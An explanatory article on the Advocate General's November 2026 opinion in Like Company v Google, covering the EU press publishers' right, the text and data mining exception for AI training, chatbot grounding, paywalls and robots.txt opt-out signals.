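# Text and data mining, grounding and paywalls in the Advocate General's opinion in Like Company v Google

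## What is the dispute, and which EU rules decide it?

*Like Company v Google Ireland* (Case C-250/25) is a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, about chatbots that answer questions with the help of news articles. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued in Hungary, claiming that Google's chatbot Gemini used articles from the publisher's websites without permission. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the EU directives that govern the dispute. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion. An Advocate General is a member of the Court who proposes a solution before the judges decide a case. The proposal does not bind the judges, who have not yet ruled.

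No earlier case on generative AI has reached the Court. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) describes two connected complaints that press publishers make about chatbots. The first is that providers take articles from publishers' websites without authorisation or payment. The second is that chatbots' summaries may replace the articles, which reduces publishers' revenue and might eventually put them out of business. According to Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026), a ruling against Google could force the company to pay fees for such content.

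### The parties and the claim

Like Company runs several web portals. The one at issue, balatonkornyeke.hu, covers the area around Lake Balaton and is free to read. The company relies on advertising, and according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), its advertising revenue depends on how many people visit each site. A reader who gets the news from a chatbot and never opens the page therefore brings in no advertising revenue. Google Ireland, the defendant, belongs to the Alphabet group and supplies Google Search and Gemini to users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

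Like Company alleges continuous infringement by Google's chatbot, first called Bard and later Gemini, from 13 June 2023 to 31 May 2024. That end date comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release on the opinion, while the Hungarian court's account of early 2025 gives 7 February 2024. The publisher says that Google reproduced its articles and made them available to the public through the chatbot, and also used them to train the language models behind it.

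Like Company relies on the press publishers' right, which the EU created in 2019. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the company confirmed at the hearing that it does not claim copyright in the articles. A journalist who writes an article has copyright in it as its author. The press publishers' right is separate and belongs to the publisher from the start, so a publisher who relies on it need not show that the journalist signed the copyright over. The right is also narrower than copyright, since it covers only online uses by companies that provide online services.

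### The dolphin article

Like Company has produced one example. On 21 July 2023, balatonkornyeke.hu reported that Kozsó, a well-known Hungarian singer, still hoped to bring freshwater dolphins to Lake Balaton and keep them in an aquarium. He said he had dreamed of this for over two decades. The article also referred to earlier stories on Like Company's sites about his stay in hospital, his interests, a prison sentence he had served in the United States and a fine for stealing electricity. The article was 579 words long, according to *First case on AI and copyright referred to the CJEU*, a post by the copyright scholar Andrés Guadamuz on the TechnoLlama blog.

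Later, an unidentified user asked Gemini for a Hungarian summary of the online press publication on balatonkornyeke.hu about Kozsó's plan to introduce dolphins into the lake. Gemini's answer described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula that would be 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, with a volume of 1,000 cubic metres. It also covered some critics' fears that the dolphins would not adapt and that the building work would harm the environment.

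Rijo reports that Szpunar found no basis in the article for the pool, its size or the public's reaction. (The figures are also inconsistent, because a full pool of those dimensions would hold 1,875 cubic metres.) Google attributes the additions to "hallucination", the tendency of language models to produce plausible but false statements, and says that they make up most of the answer. Szpunar doubts that this particular answer infringes anything.

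The example is less substantial than the early commentary suggested. When the Hungarian court sent its questions to Luxembourg, the official summary did not reproduce Gemini's answer and recorded only that the chatbot had given a detailed response that included a summary of the published information. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, written before the opinion, Bonadio (2026) took this to mean that Gemini had accurately restated the article's key information, but the details above contradict that reading. Guadamuz was more suspicious and wondered how a summary of so short an article could be detailed. He tried the prompt on several chatbots, and ChatGPT and Gemini answered it, but Claude, Perplexity and DeepSeek did not. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, called the reference "factually murky" and urged the Court to be cautious.

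Like Company's lawyer, Gyula Rátz, told the judges at the hearing that the dolphin example was one illustration of a continuous use of the company's publications, according to Courthouse News' *News publisher rails against lack of compensation for Google AI overviews*. Google's lawyer, Albrecht Conrad, replied that nothing in the Hungarian proceedings showed Gemini reproducing a specific article. The Court therefore has to interpret the law for a practice that the publisher describes as widespread, but has only one, rather odd, example on file.

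### Training and grounding

A chatbot such as Gemini can use a news article in two quite different ways, and the legal analysis depends on keeping them apart.

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what text it produces, by processing large amounts of text before anyone uses the model. The trained model then writes by repeatedly predicting the next word from patterns in the text it has processed.

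Grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), means fetching web pages in real time and giving their text to the model so that it can answer a user's query. A chatbot needs it for current affairs because the model's training ended before the latest news.

Much of the confusion in the case comes from the Hungarian court's description of the technology. The court wrote that Gemini is neither a database nor an information retrieval system and has no fixed store from which to pull content on request, but also that the chatbot uses the Google Search database to collect data. Both statements can be true. The model itself holds no library of articles, but the service around it can look up an article and give the model the text to use when predicting its next words. At the hearing, Google's lawyers stressed the prediction, arguing that the model constructs new text from probabilities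 and so can produce something that resembles an existing article without copying a stored passage.

The dolphin answer more likely came from the look-up than from training, because the user named a website and asked for a summary of a particular article on it. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in Lake Balaton* (2025) concluded, a year and a half before the opinion, that on the facts found by the court in Budapest, the alleged infringement was very unlikely to result from copies made during training. Szpunar reasons along the same lines, and the part of his opinion that he regards as relevant to the dispute is about grounding.

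### The two directives

An EU directive requires each member state to write certain rules into its national law. The Budapest court will therefore apply the Hungarian copyright act of 1999. But the court considers the relevant Hungarian provisions essentially identical to those of two directives, so the meaning of the directives will decide the case.

Directive 2001/29 (the InfoSoc Directive) defines the two acts Like Company complains about. The reproduction right in Article 2 lets its holder authorise or prohibit copying of any kind, whether direct or indirect, temporary or permanent, in whole or in part, by any means and in any form. This is broad enough to cover a momentary copy inside a computer system that no one ever reads, which is why grounding raises a separate question from the answer on the user's screen. The making-available right in Article 3(2) lets its holder authorise or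 prohibit offering the protected material, by wire or wireless means, so that members of the public can access it from a place and at a time they choose. Posting a recording on an open website is a typical example.

Directive 2019/790 on copyright in the Digital Single Market (the CDSM Directive) extended these rights to press publishers, who did not hold them in 2001. Under Article 15(1), publishers established in a member state have the rights in Articles 2 and 3(2) of the InfoSoc Directive over the online use of their press publications by "information society service providers", a term that covers search engines, social networks and chatbots. Article 2(4) defines a press publication as a collection made up mainly of journalistic writing that appears under a single title, such as a newspaper or magazine, is meant to inform the general public, and is published under the editorial responsibility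 and control of a service provider.

Two limits on this right matter for chatbots. A service may use individual words or very short extracts without permission, and the right protects only an article's form of expression, so anyone may repeat the facts. The directive doesn't say how many words count as a "very short extract", and the parties disagree about what qualifies. Like Company argues that only the title may be used without permission. It also objects to measuring an extract against the length of the article, because a fixed share of a long text could be long enough to do real economic harm. Google says that the chatbot's answers stay within what the directive allows, and that a right covering every extract would upset the balance between the publishers' investment and the public's freedom of information.

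In Szpunar's view, a publisher does not lose this protection by putting its articles on the open web itself. He addressed the point two weeks after the Like Company opinion, in another case about a Belgian law on payments to publishers (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026). He considers that the press publishers' right does not apply where publishers themselves make their publications available on an online service. If a provider then reuses one of those articles, however, that reuse is a separate act and the publisher's exclusive right covers it. This opinion does not bind the Court either, but it fits the situation of a free website like balatonkornyeke.hu.

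The CDSM Directive also contains the text and data mining (TDM) exception, on which the argument about AI training depends. Article 2(2) defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 4 lets anyone make copies for that purpose, commercially or otherwise, on two conditions. The person copying must have lawful access to the material, for example because it is openly published or covered by a subscription. The rightholder must also not have reserved the use under Article 4(3), and a reservation for material on the internet must be machine-readable. The exception expressly applies to the press publishers' right as well as to copyright, but it excuses only copying, so a company cannot use it to defend making an article available to the public.

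A court deciding a claim like this one must ask, in order, whether a service provider used a press publication online, whether it reproduced or made available more than facts and very short extracts, and whether an exception excuses the act. Google contests almost every step. It denies that an answer in a chat window is a reproduction, or that it makes anything available to a "new public", since every internet user could already read the free article. If the Court disagrees, Google relies on the TDM exception and on an older exception for certain temporary copies in Article 5(1) of the InfoSoc Directive. As for training, Google says that none took place in Hungary, so Hungarian law does not apply to it. Like Company warned the judges that if the place of training mattered, technology companies could escape EU copyright rules by moving their servers abroad.

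### The four questions

The Budapest court put four questions to the Court of Justice. They are not numbered in the order in which a chatbot is built and used, so they are easier to follow when grouped by subject.

| Subject | Question | What the Hungarian court asks |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2 | Is training a chatbot's language model, by observing and matching patterns, an act of reproduction under Article 15(1) of the CDSM Directive and Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive? |
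| Training | 3 | If so, does the TDM exception in Article 4 of the CDSM Directive cover the copying of lawfully accessible works? |
| Answers | 1 | When an answer displays text partly identical to a publisher's web page, and long enough for Article 15 to protect it, is that a communication to the public? If so, does it matter that the chatbot merely predicts the next word? |
| Answers | 4 | When a user's instruction matches or refers to the text of a press publication, and the answer displays some or all of its content, does the chatbot's provider reproduce the publication? |

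In these questions, the Hungarian judges asked about pattern-matching and next-word prediction, which is how a model generates text, but not about grounding, the step in which the service fetches the article. Szpunar addresses grounding under questions 1 and 4. He considers questions 2 and 3 hypothetical, because nothing suggests that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles and because, in his view, training is not an online use of a press publication. He still discusses training at length, but warns that some of his views on the hypothetical matters are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

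### From Budapest to Luxembourg

The procedure is a request for a preliminary ruling. A national court that is unsure what EU law means suspends its own case and asks the Court of Justice to interpret it. The national court then decides who wins, but it must follow that interpretation, as must any other national court that faces a similar problem. A dispute over a regional news site can therefore settle the rules for chatbots across the EU. Like Company asked for the reference, arguing that both sides needed to know how the Court reads the law before they could frame their arguments properly. The Budapest court agreed. It had never dealt with such a question and was unsure whether legislation that predates AI chatbots covers them.

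The Budapest court decided on 10 March 2025 to refer the questions, which reached the Court on 3 April 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* dates the hearing to 10 March 2026. Fifteen judges sat as the Grand Chamber, which the Court uses for important cases, and its President, Koen Lenaerts, presided. The European Commission and several member states also took part, according to Hengeler Mueller, the law firm that represents Google. The Commission's lawyers urged the judges to separate the training of a model from what it later produces. They argued that detecting patterns across large datasets does not in itself reproduce protected works, though the assessment depends on how a system operates in practice.

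Google's account of chatbots as generating new text is weaker if language models can memorise existing text. At the hearing, Octavia Spineanu-Matei, the judge-rapporteur (the judge who prepares the draft judgment), asked whether Google accepted that this may happen, whatever the chatbot's intended purpose. Conrad conceded that nobody can rule it out in a statistical system, but repeated that there was no evidence of it here.

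Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026, although it was due on 3 September. His task is to propose a legal solution in complete independence from the parties and the judges. The opinion does not decide the case, so neither Google nor Like Company has won or lost. It gives some indication of how the Court may rule, because the Court often follows its Advocates General (Cornelißen, 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*). The judges have begun deliberating and have not set a date for the judgment.

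*The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) and the Court's press release describe the core of Szpunar's proposal in the same way. He proposes that the Court decline to answer the two training questions, although the TDM exception does, as a rule, permit training. In his view, grounding a chatbot's answer in a press article can infringe the publisher's reproduction right either when the chatbot gets round a paywall or another effective technical measure against access or scraping, or when its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. The chatbot as a rule also makes the article available to the public if such reuse is systematic. The provider is responsible where these acts are inherent in its business model or it has failed to take adequate measures against them.

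## Does the text and data mining exception allow AI training?

Szpunar thinks the text and data mining exception generally allows AI training, but he advises the Court not to rule on the point in this case. The Court of Justice answers a national court's questions only when the answers are needed to decide a real dispute, and it declines to answer hypothetical ones. Szpunar considers questions 2 and 3, the two about training, hypothetical.

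At points 47 to 50, the Advocate General finds nothing to support the assumption that Google trained the Gemini models on Like Company's articles. The chatbot's answer about dolphins is poor evidence of such training, since the answer more plausibly came from grounding.

Szpunar also does not regard training as an "online use" of a press publication, which is what Article 15(1) of the CDSM Directive covers, because no reader receives anything at that stage. If the Court agrees, press publishers could not invoke their Article 15 right against training, however strong their evidence. They would have to rely on copyright in the articles, which Like Company has not claimed.

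This reading is in some tension with Article 4, which lists the press publishers' right among the rights that the TDM exception limits. If mining an article never fell under that right, there would be no reason to list it. But mining covers more than training, and a service that analyses news pages as they appear could well be using them online, so the two provisions can be reconciled.

The rest of Szpunar's discussion of training is therefore unnecessary to the ruling he proposes. He includes it to assist the Court, which makes the opinion much longer than usual, and some of it is provisional. It also goes beyond the dispute because it covers protected works in general, so it concerns novelists and photographers at least as much as Like Company. Google was still quick to use it. According to AFP's *IA* (2026), a company spokesperson stressed that the Advocate General recognises that EU law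 allows training on publicly accessible information.

### Training outside the EU

Copyright is territorial, so an author holds a separate right in each country, and each right covers only what people do there. If a company copies a French novel onto a server in Ohio, American law, not French law, governs that copy. Szpunar therefore begins his substantive analysis by asking whether EU law can protect rightholders against training carried out outside the EU, a point the parties had disputed.

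The Advocate General accepts that Article 15(1) can regulate grounding, where a chatbot uses articles to answer users' queries, without breaching the principle of territoriality. Training is harder to connect to the EU, because a developer can finish all the copying in another country before anyone in the EU uses the chatbot.

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting rights reservations under Article 4(3) of the CDSM Directive. Under recital 106, anyone who places such a model on the EU market should comply, wherever the training took place. This gives foreign developers a reason to follow EU rules, but a recital only explains a law and cannot extend copyright to copies made abroad.

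The English case *Getty Images v Stability AI* shows how much the place of training can matter. Getty, a picture agency, accused Stability AI of training an image generator on Getty's photographs. It dropped that part of its claim during the trial in 2025 because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

### Copies before, during and after training

Szpunar concludes that training involves acts of reproduction, the legal term for copying. If it did not, developers would need no exception and could ignore its conditions. He considers the stages before training, training itself and the finished model separately.

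The stages before training are the easiest to analyse. A developer's software downloads web pages, strips out menus and advertisements, removes duplicates and stores the remaining text in a dataset. Each stored article is a copy. PACE, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU), finds that copying occurs in scraping the web, in creating, publishing and downloading datasets, and in the training itself.

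During training, the software loads stretches of text into memory, splits them into tokens (words or fragments of words), and represents each token as a list of numbers. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. The European Commission was referring to this stage when it argued that detecting patterns is not in itself reproduction.

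The legal scholar Philipp Hacker addressed that argument in Verfassungsblog's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (2025). He left open whether the mathematical steps count as separate copies, but noted that the system must hold the text at least briefly before converting it into numbers. That is enough for a reproduction, because the reproduction right covers temporary and partial copies. In *Infopaq*, the Court held that even eleven words can be a reproduction if they are original. The purpose of the copying matters only when a court considers whether an exception applies.

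Szpunar's conclusion that training reproduces works favours rightholders, even though he then finds an exception. A publisher's reservation has legal force only because the copying would need permission without the exception.

It is harder to decide whether the finished model is itself a copy. Its parameters can't be read as text, but models sometimes memorise passages from their training text, and a suitable prompt can make them reproduce such a passage almost word for word. Hacker considers it reasonable to treat a model that can reproduce its training material as a copy, though he expected the Court to avoid the question.

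If the model is itself a copy, a company that stores it on a server in the EU makes a copy there, and training it abroad no longer keeps the company outside EU copyright law. The text and data mining exception would also fit less well, because Article 4(2) lets a company keep its copies only for as long as mining requires, while a memorised passage remains in the parameters for as long as the model exists.

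Courts have already disagreed about whether AI models contain copies of the works used to train them. In *Getty Images*, the High Court in London held in November 2025 that an image model was not an infringing copy under UK law, because it did not store the photographs used to train it. A week later, a court in Munich found that OpenAI's language models contained copies of song lyrics.

### Why the exception covers training

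Besides Article 4, the CDSM Directive has a TDM exception in Article 3 for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that carry out scientific research, and rightholders cannot opt out of it. William Fry, a law firm, reports that Like Company objected to training partly because Google did not carry it out for legitimate scientific research. That objection would defeat a defence under Article 3 but not one under Article 4, which does not require scientific research.

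Szpunar concludes, as Hacker had in July 2025, that Article 4 covers the training of language models. He interprets the article by its wording, context and purpose, as EU courts usually do, and starts with the directive's definition of text and data mining. Training is automated and analyses text. In his view it also generates information, as the definition requires, directly in the model's parameters and indirectly in the answers they make possible. The definition lists patterns, trends and correlations as such information, but the list is not exhaustive.

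The AI Act, which is part of the context, requires providers of general-purpose models to respect reservations under the TDM exception. This would be odd if the exception did not apply to those models. Recital 105 of the Act also refers to the TDM exceptions in connection with generative models. On the exception's purpose, Hacker points to recital 18 of the CDSM Directive, which recognises that mining can lead to new applications or technologies.

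A developer must still meet the two conditions of Article 4. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar excludes training on material taken from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or obtained by circumventing technical measures, and requires developers to respect reservations. Google's statement that EU law permits training on publicly accessible information is therefore too broad without the qualification that the rightholder must not have opted out.

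The wording leaves room for doubt. A company that mines medical articles for links between a drug and its side effects wants only the facts, whereas a company that trains a chatbot also uses the prose to help the model write well. Training therefore arguably uses the authors' expression rather than merely extracting information from it. Hacker accepts that a narrower reading of Article 4 is possible, because generative training is more extensive than older forms of mining and its products may compete with the works used. He would address those concerns through a new compensation scheme rather than exclude training from the exception.

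A weaker objection is that the exception is too old to cover generative AI. The EU adopted the CDSM Directive in April 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. The European Copyright Society (2025) points out in its opinion on generative AI that the exceptions predate such tools, and PACE adds that they place the burden on rightholders to opt out. Both points are good reasons to ask whether the law needs changing, but they are less relevant to what it means now, because the definition covers "any" automated analytical technique and courts often apply general words to later inventions.

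The AI Act is harder for critics to explain away. The copyright scholar Martin Senftleben writes in *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* on Kluwer Copyright Blog that the legislature quite clearly assumed that developers could rely on the TDM exceptions. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called the Act's reference to the CDSM Directive inadequate in a draft report of June 2025, but his criticism makes most sense if the legislature did choose to apply the Directive's exceptions to AI training. The Court could still disagree, because a later law cannot change an earlier one just by assuming what it means, but it would then have to explain what Article 53(1)(c) of the Act is for.

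### The three-step test

Even if the wording of an exception covers AI training, the exception must also pass the three-step test. It may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. States first adopted this test in Stockholm in 1967, when they revised the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS Agreement contains a version of it, as does Article 5(5) of the InfoSoc Directive, which Article 7(2) of the CDSM Directive applies to the TDM exceptions. Szpunar finds that training under Article 4 satisfies every part of the test, so he sees no reason to read the exception more narrowly.

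Exceptions must be confined to special cases so that they do not become the general rule. Any company can use Article 4 on any scale, but it permits only copying for the purpose of mining, and only under two conditions. Szpunar accepts that the exception is a special case.

Normal exploitation means, roughly, the ways rightholders ordinarily earn money from a work. Some of Szpunar's own premises seem to help the other side. According to Schrepel's catalogue of the opinion's statements about markets, Szpunar says that a market for training licences already exists (point 122) and that free training would reduce licensing revenue (point 135). If publishers already sell such licences, an exception that lets developers train without one appears to take away part of an existing business.

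There are two replies. First, every exception costs rightholders the fees they could have charged for the use it permits, so if lost fees were enough to show a conflict, hardly any exception could survive. Second, Article 4 leaves a licensing market in place, because a publisher that reserves its rights can still sell permission. This second reply holds only to the extent that reserving rights works in practice.

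A chatbot can also harm an author by producing new texts that people read instead of the author's. Szpunar's premise at point 130 is that copyright does not protect against competition as such. Authors can stop others from copying their detective novels but not from writing new ones, and the same principle applies when a machine writes them.

In the opinion, Szpunar analyses training and the chatbot's answers separately and reaches different conclusions about them. He had seemed less willing to separate the two at the hearing. Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?*, described a line of his questioning on this subject as particularly problematic.

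The last step allows some harm to rightholders if it is not unreasonable. Compensation can reduce a serious prejudice to an acceptable one. Szpunar observes that individual licensing would carry high transaction costs (point 137). A developer that trains on billions of pages would have to find and negotiate with a vast number of owners, many of whom would receive less than the negotiation cost. He adds that a tariff, meaning a set rate that all users pay, may be preferable to individual deals when these costs are high (point 151). Article 4 contains no tariff, so the EU legislature would have to introduce one. Even without a tariff, Szpunar finds no unreasonable prejudice, although rightholders who do not opt out receive nothing.

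Schrepel regards the premises about competition and tariffs as standard, but he criticizes the opinion's evidence. He counts 34 points in which Szpunar makes a claim about the market, on training or on chatbots' answers, and finds that 18 cite no source. The missing sources matter most for the claims about licensing, because the size of the existing market and the revenue at risk are measurable.

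### The dispute among scholars

Some scholars think the exception fails the three-step test. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* summarises a forthcoming article which concludes that the EU's TDM framework, taken as a whole, does not comply. On its reading, if a use conflicts with normal exploitation, the exception is invalid at the second step even if rightholders are compensated, because compensation becomes relevant only at the third.

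The article finds possible conflicts in three markets. The first is the market for training licences. The second is the market for original works that a model's output closely copies, although the article concedes that scholars dispute whether output should count against an exception for training. The third and most novel category is "functional substitution at scale", in which outputs copy no particular work but serve the same purpose as human work, seem interchangeable with it to users and displace it across a whole segment of the market. The article cites Amazon's decision to restrict self-publishing on Kindle after a flood of AI-generated books.

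The evidence for the licensing market is weaker than the post suggests. The post says that Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in the American case *Bartz v. Anthropic* puts a price on training data, but the settlement concerned books that the company had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already held that training on the books was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. The settlement is therefore little evidence of the price of a licence to train on lawfully obtained books.

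*Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, a paper on the Like Company reference, also challenges the use of the TDM exception for generative AI and argues that this use is incompatible with the three-step test. The paper accepts that a substitute for a work does not infringe copyright merely by being a substitute, but argues that substitution is still relevant when a court decides whether an exception applies.

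Senftleben disagrees, for a reason close to Szpunar's premise about competition. Article 5(5) refers to a normal exploitation of "the work", and copyright has never given authors control over ideas, concepts or styles. Income that an author loses to a machine writing in a similar style is therefore not income from exploiting the work in the legal sense. If the machine copies protected expression, the author can sue over that output, because the TDM exception does not cover that output.

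He also thinks authors would gain little from winning the argument. Without the exception, developers could train on open material or buy licences from the owners of large catalogues, and their systems could still imitate everyone else's work. An individual author would face the same competition without being paid. Lawmakers would also lose the option of combining an exception with compulsory payment, since an exception that conflicts with normal exploitation is not permissible even if authors are paid.

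Senftleben supports Szpunar's conclusion on the second step but is more doubtful about the third. He writes that free use of human works in training raises the question of parasitic use and may cause unreasonable prejudice, which fair remuneration could cure. He suggests that developers pay either when they train a model or when they market it, and that collecting societies distribute the money to authors and other rightholders. Hacker also prefers a statutory royalty or a levy to requiring developers to obtain consent first. Even *Training Data, Market Dilution* would allow much commercial training in return for a levy, and would require the author's permission mainly where the training material or the outputs compete directly with existing works.

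Szpunar's conclusion is therefore most open to challenge at the third step. Scholars who accept his reading of Article 4 still doubt that rightholders should receive nothing, and his own remark about tariffs shows that he sees an alternative.

Eleonora Rosati, a law professor at Stockholm University, argues in The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) that some unlicensed AI development falls outside the exceptions' own terms, even without applying the three-step test. The case cites her research, according to the university's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026). Her argument is compatible with Szpunar's view that the exception covers training "as a rule", but if she is right, developers cannot treat that rule as a general permission.

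Unlike those who think the exception is too generous, the European Copyright Society worries about a broad ruling for the publisher. In its comment on the case, Péter Mezei, Martin Kretschmer, Thomas Margoni and Alexander Peukert warn that such a ruling could move Europe towards a licensing economy, in which people need permission, and usually have to pay, to analyse and reuse information that copyright has so far left free. But the society does support payment. In its 2025 opinion, it had asked the Commission to look for the best way to secure remuneration, including through remuneration rights. These rights give authors an income without letting any one owner block the use.

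### Two German rulings

German courts have already applied the national versions of the TDM exceptions to AI, in two cases about different kinds of copy.

In *Kneschke v LAION*, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles datasets of links to images with matching descriptions, which developers use to train image generators. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency's website to check with software whether the image matched its description. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 under the exception for scientific research. On 10 December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal and held that the general exception, the German version of Article 4, also covered the download. It found that the agency's reservation, written in ordinary language, was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021.

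*GEMA v OpenAI* concerned copies in the model itself. GEMA, a German collecting society for music, showed that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I ruled largely in GEMA's favour on nine songs. It held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of the lyrics in their parameters, even though they stored them only as numerical values. The court found that the TDM exception did not apply because it covers copies made to analyse a text, whereas a model that has memorised the text holds the work itself and not just information about it. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in the chatbot's answers.

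The Hamburg and Munich courts reached different outcomes, but a court could follow both rulings. The Hamburg case concerned a copy made while preparing a dataset, and the Munich case concerned text that could still be retrieved from the model after training. A court could therefore allow developers to copy works for training but hold them liable for whatever the model memorises. That would be consistent with most of Szpunar's reading of Article 4, but it would make the exception much less valuable to developers, who cannot fully predict which passages a model will retain.

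The Munich ruling is of limited use to Like Company. GEMA could show that the model reproduced the lyrics almost word for word, and famous lyrics appear on so many websites that training data is likely to contain them many times. Like Company has one chatbot answer about a local news story, and much of it did not come from the article.

Neither ruling was final when issued. The Munich judgment was open to appeal, and the Hamburg Higher Regional Court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. A court of last resort must normally refer an unresolved question of EU law to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) if its decision depends on the answer. If the CJEU follows Szpunar and leaves questions 2 and 3 unanswered, a case of this kind, in which the copying has been established, would give it a firmer basis for deciding whether Article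 4 covers training.

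## How does a publisher opt out, and does an open website imply consent?

If Article 4 of the CDSM Directive covers the training of language models, as Szpunar thinks, a rightholder who wants to keep a work out of training has to opt out. Under Article 4(3), the rightholder must have "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner".

The reservation must be express, so an ordinary copyright notice, which doesn't mention mining, is unlikely to be enough. The appropriate manner depends on whether the work is online. If it isn't, a contract or a public declaration can be enough. For material on the open internet, recital 18 allows only machine-readable means, which makes sense when only a program reads the page. The recital's examples are metadata and a website's terms and conditions.

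The reservation must also come from someone who holds a right. In Szpunar's view, a publisher could opt out of training only if it had acquired copyright from its journalists.

### How robots.txt works

The usual way to opt out is robots.txt, a plain text file that a website keeps at a fixed address. Crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically, are supposed to read it first. The file consists of groups. Each group names a crawler, or a "token" that stands for a particular use, and lists the parts of the site that the rule allows or refuses. A short file for a news site might look like this:

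```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

The slash means the whole site. The first group allows Googlebot, which collects pages for Google Search, and the second blocks Google-Extended, Google's token for Gemini. A group can also set different rules for different parts of a site. If two rules conflict, the one with the longer, more specific path applies. This makes it possible to block an entire archive except for one page, as Google's sample does.

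Crawlers can technically ignore robots.txt, and specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* advises publishers with paid content to keep their logins in place. But under Article 4(3), a developer that ignores a valid reservation can no longer rely on the exception. Whether a file that crawlers can ignore counts as a technical measure matters for the law on paywalls.

### What Google-Extended controls

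Google-Extended is a robots.txt token, not a crawler. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Googlebot and Google's other existing crawlers fetch the page, and Google's systems then check robots.txt to determine how they may use the copy. No request arrives under the name Google-Extended, so a publisher can't tell from its server logs whether Google has respected the token.

The token covers both training future Gemini models and grounding answers in the Gemini apps and in Vertex AI, Google's service for software developers. A site has to accept or refuse both uses, because Google's documentation offers no way to refuse training while allowing grounding (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). Refusing them does not remove a site from Google Search or lower its ranking, according to Google's wording in Search Engine Journal's *Google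 Updates Gemini/Vertex AI User Agent Documentation*.

The token also has no effect on AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's search results, or on AI Mode, the conversational version of Search. Google treats both as part of Search. Publishers can limit the text that appears there with page tags such as "nosnippet". In June 2026 Google also began to offer a separate opt-out in Search Console, its dashboard for site owners. This opt-out does not affect ordinary results or cover training. Southern (2026) pointed out in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* that publishers did not yet have the click data they needed to decide whether to use it.

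### Which reservations the opinion accepts

Cornelißen reports that Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a common way to reserve rights and expressly includes Google-Extended. He would also accept a reservation in a website's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand it. He thinks uniform standards would be ideal and expects them to come.

The test for terms of use is the least predictable part of the opt-out rules. It depends on the state of the technology, so it is compatible with the Hamburg appeal court's ruling in LAION's favour, which judged a reservation in ordinary language by the standards of 2021. The same reservation might be valid today. A company that sells software for interpreting text would find it awkward to argue that its own crawler could not interpret a one-line prohibition. But a crawler need not include a language model, and a publisher cannot easily find out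 what a particular crawler can interpret, so robots.txt is the safer choice.

A publisher also needs to know whether developers respect its reservation. Cornelißen writes that Szpunar refers here to the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The summary may not help a small publisher much, because the European Commission's template asks large developers to name only the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. A local news site could easily be missing from the list even if a developer had copied the whole site. The list also names sites rather than articles and covers only training, so it doesn't show which pages a chatbot fetches to answer questions.

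### The shared signal against training

Until recently, a publisher that wanted to refuse all AI training had to find out what each company called its crawler or token and write a separate rule for each. On 30 October 2026, four days before the opinion, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said that they would honour a common signal. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, had written the specification, and he submitted it that day to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft's example, which Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces, is an ordinary robots.txt group that names a use instead of a crawler:

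```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This disallows training on everything except the press kit, but it does not stop crawlers from fetching the pages. An existing rule for all crawlers, written with an asterisk, does not count as a training preference, so a site that already blocks all crawlers would still have to add the new group.

No company has announced that it already honours the signal. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, and Google intends to follow in early 2027. OpenAI has given a timeframe of the coming months, and Anthropic has begun work but given no date. The specification is still one person's draft and has no formal standing at the IETF, but Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, thinks that adoption by such large companies could make it a standard in practice. For now, publishers should keep their existing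 rules. If the validity of a reservation in terms of use depends on whether current crawlers can understand it, a signal that no crawler yet reads may also be invalid.

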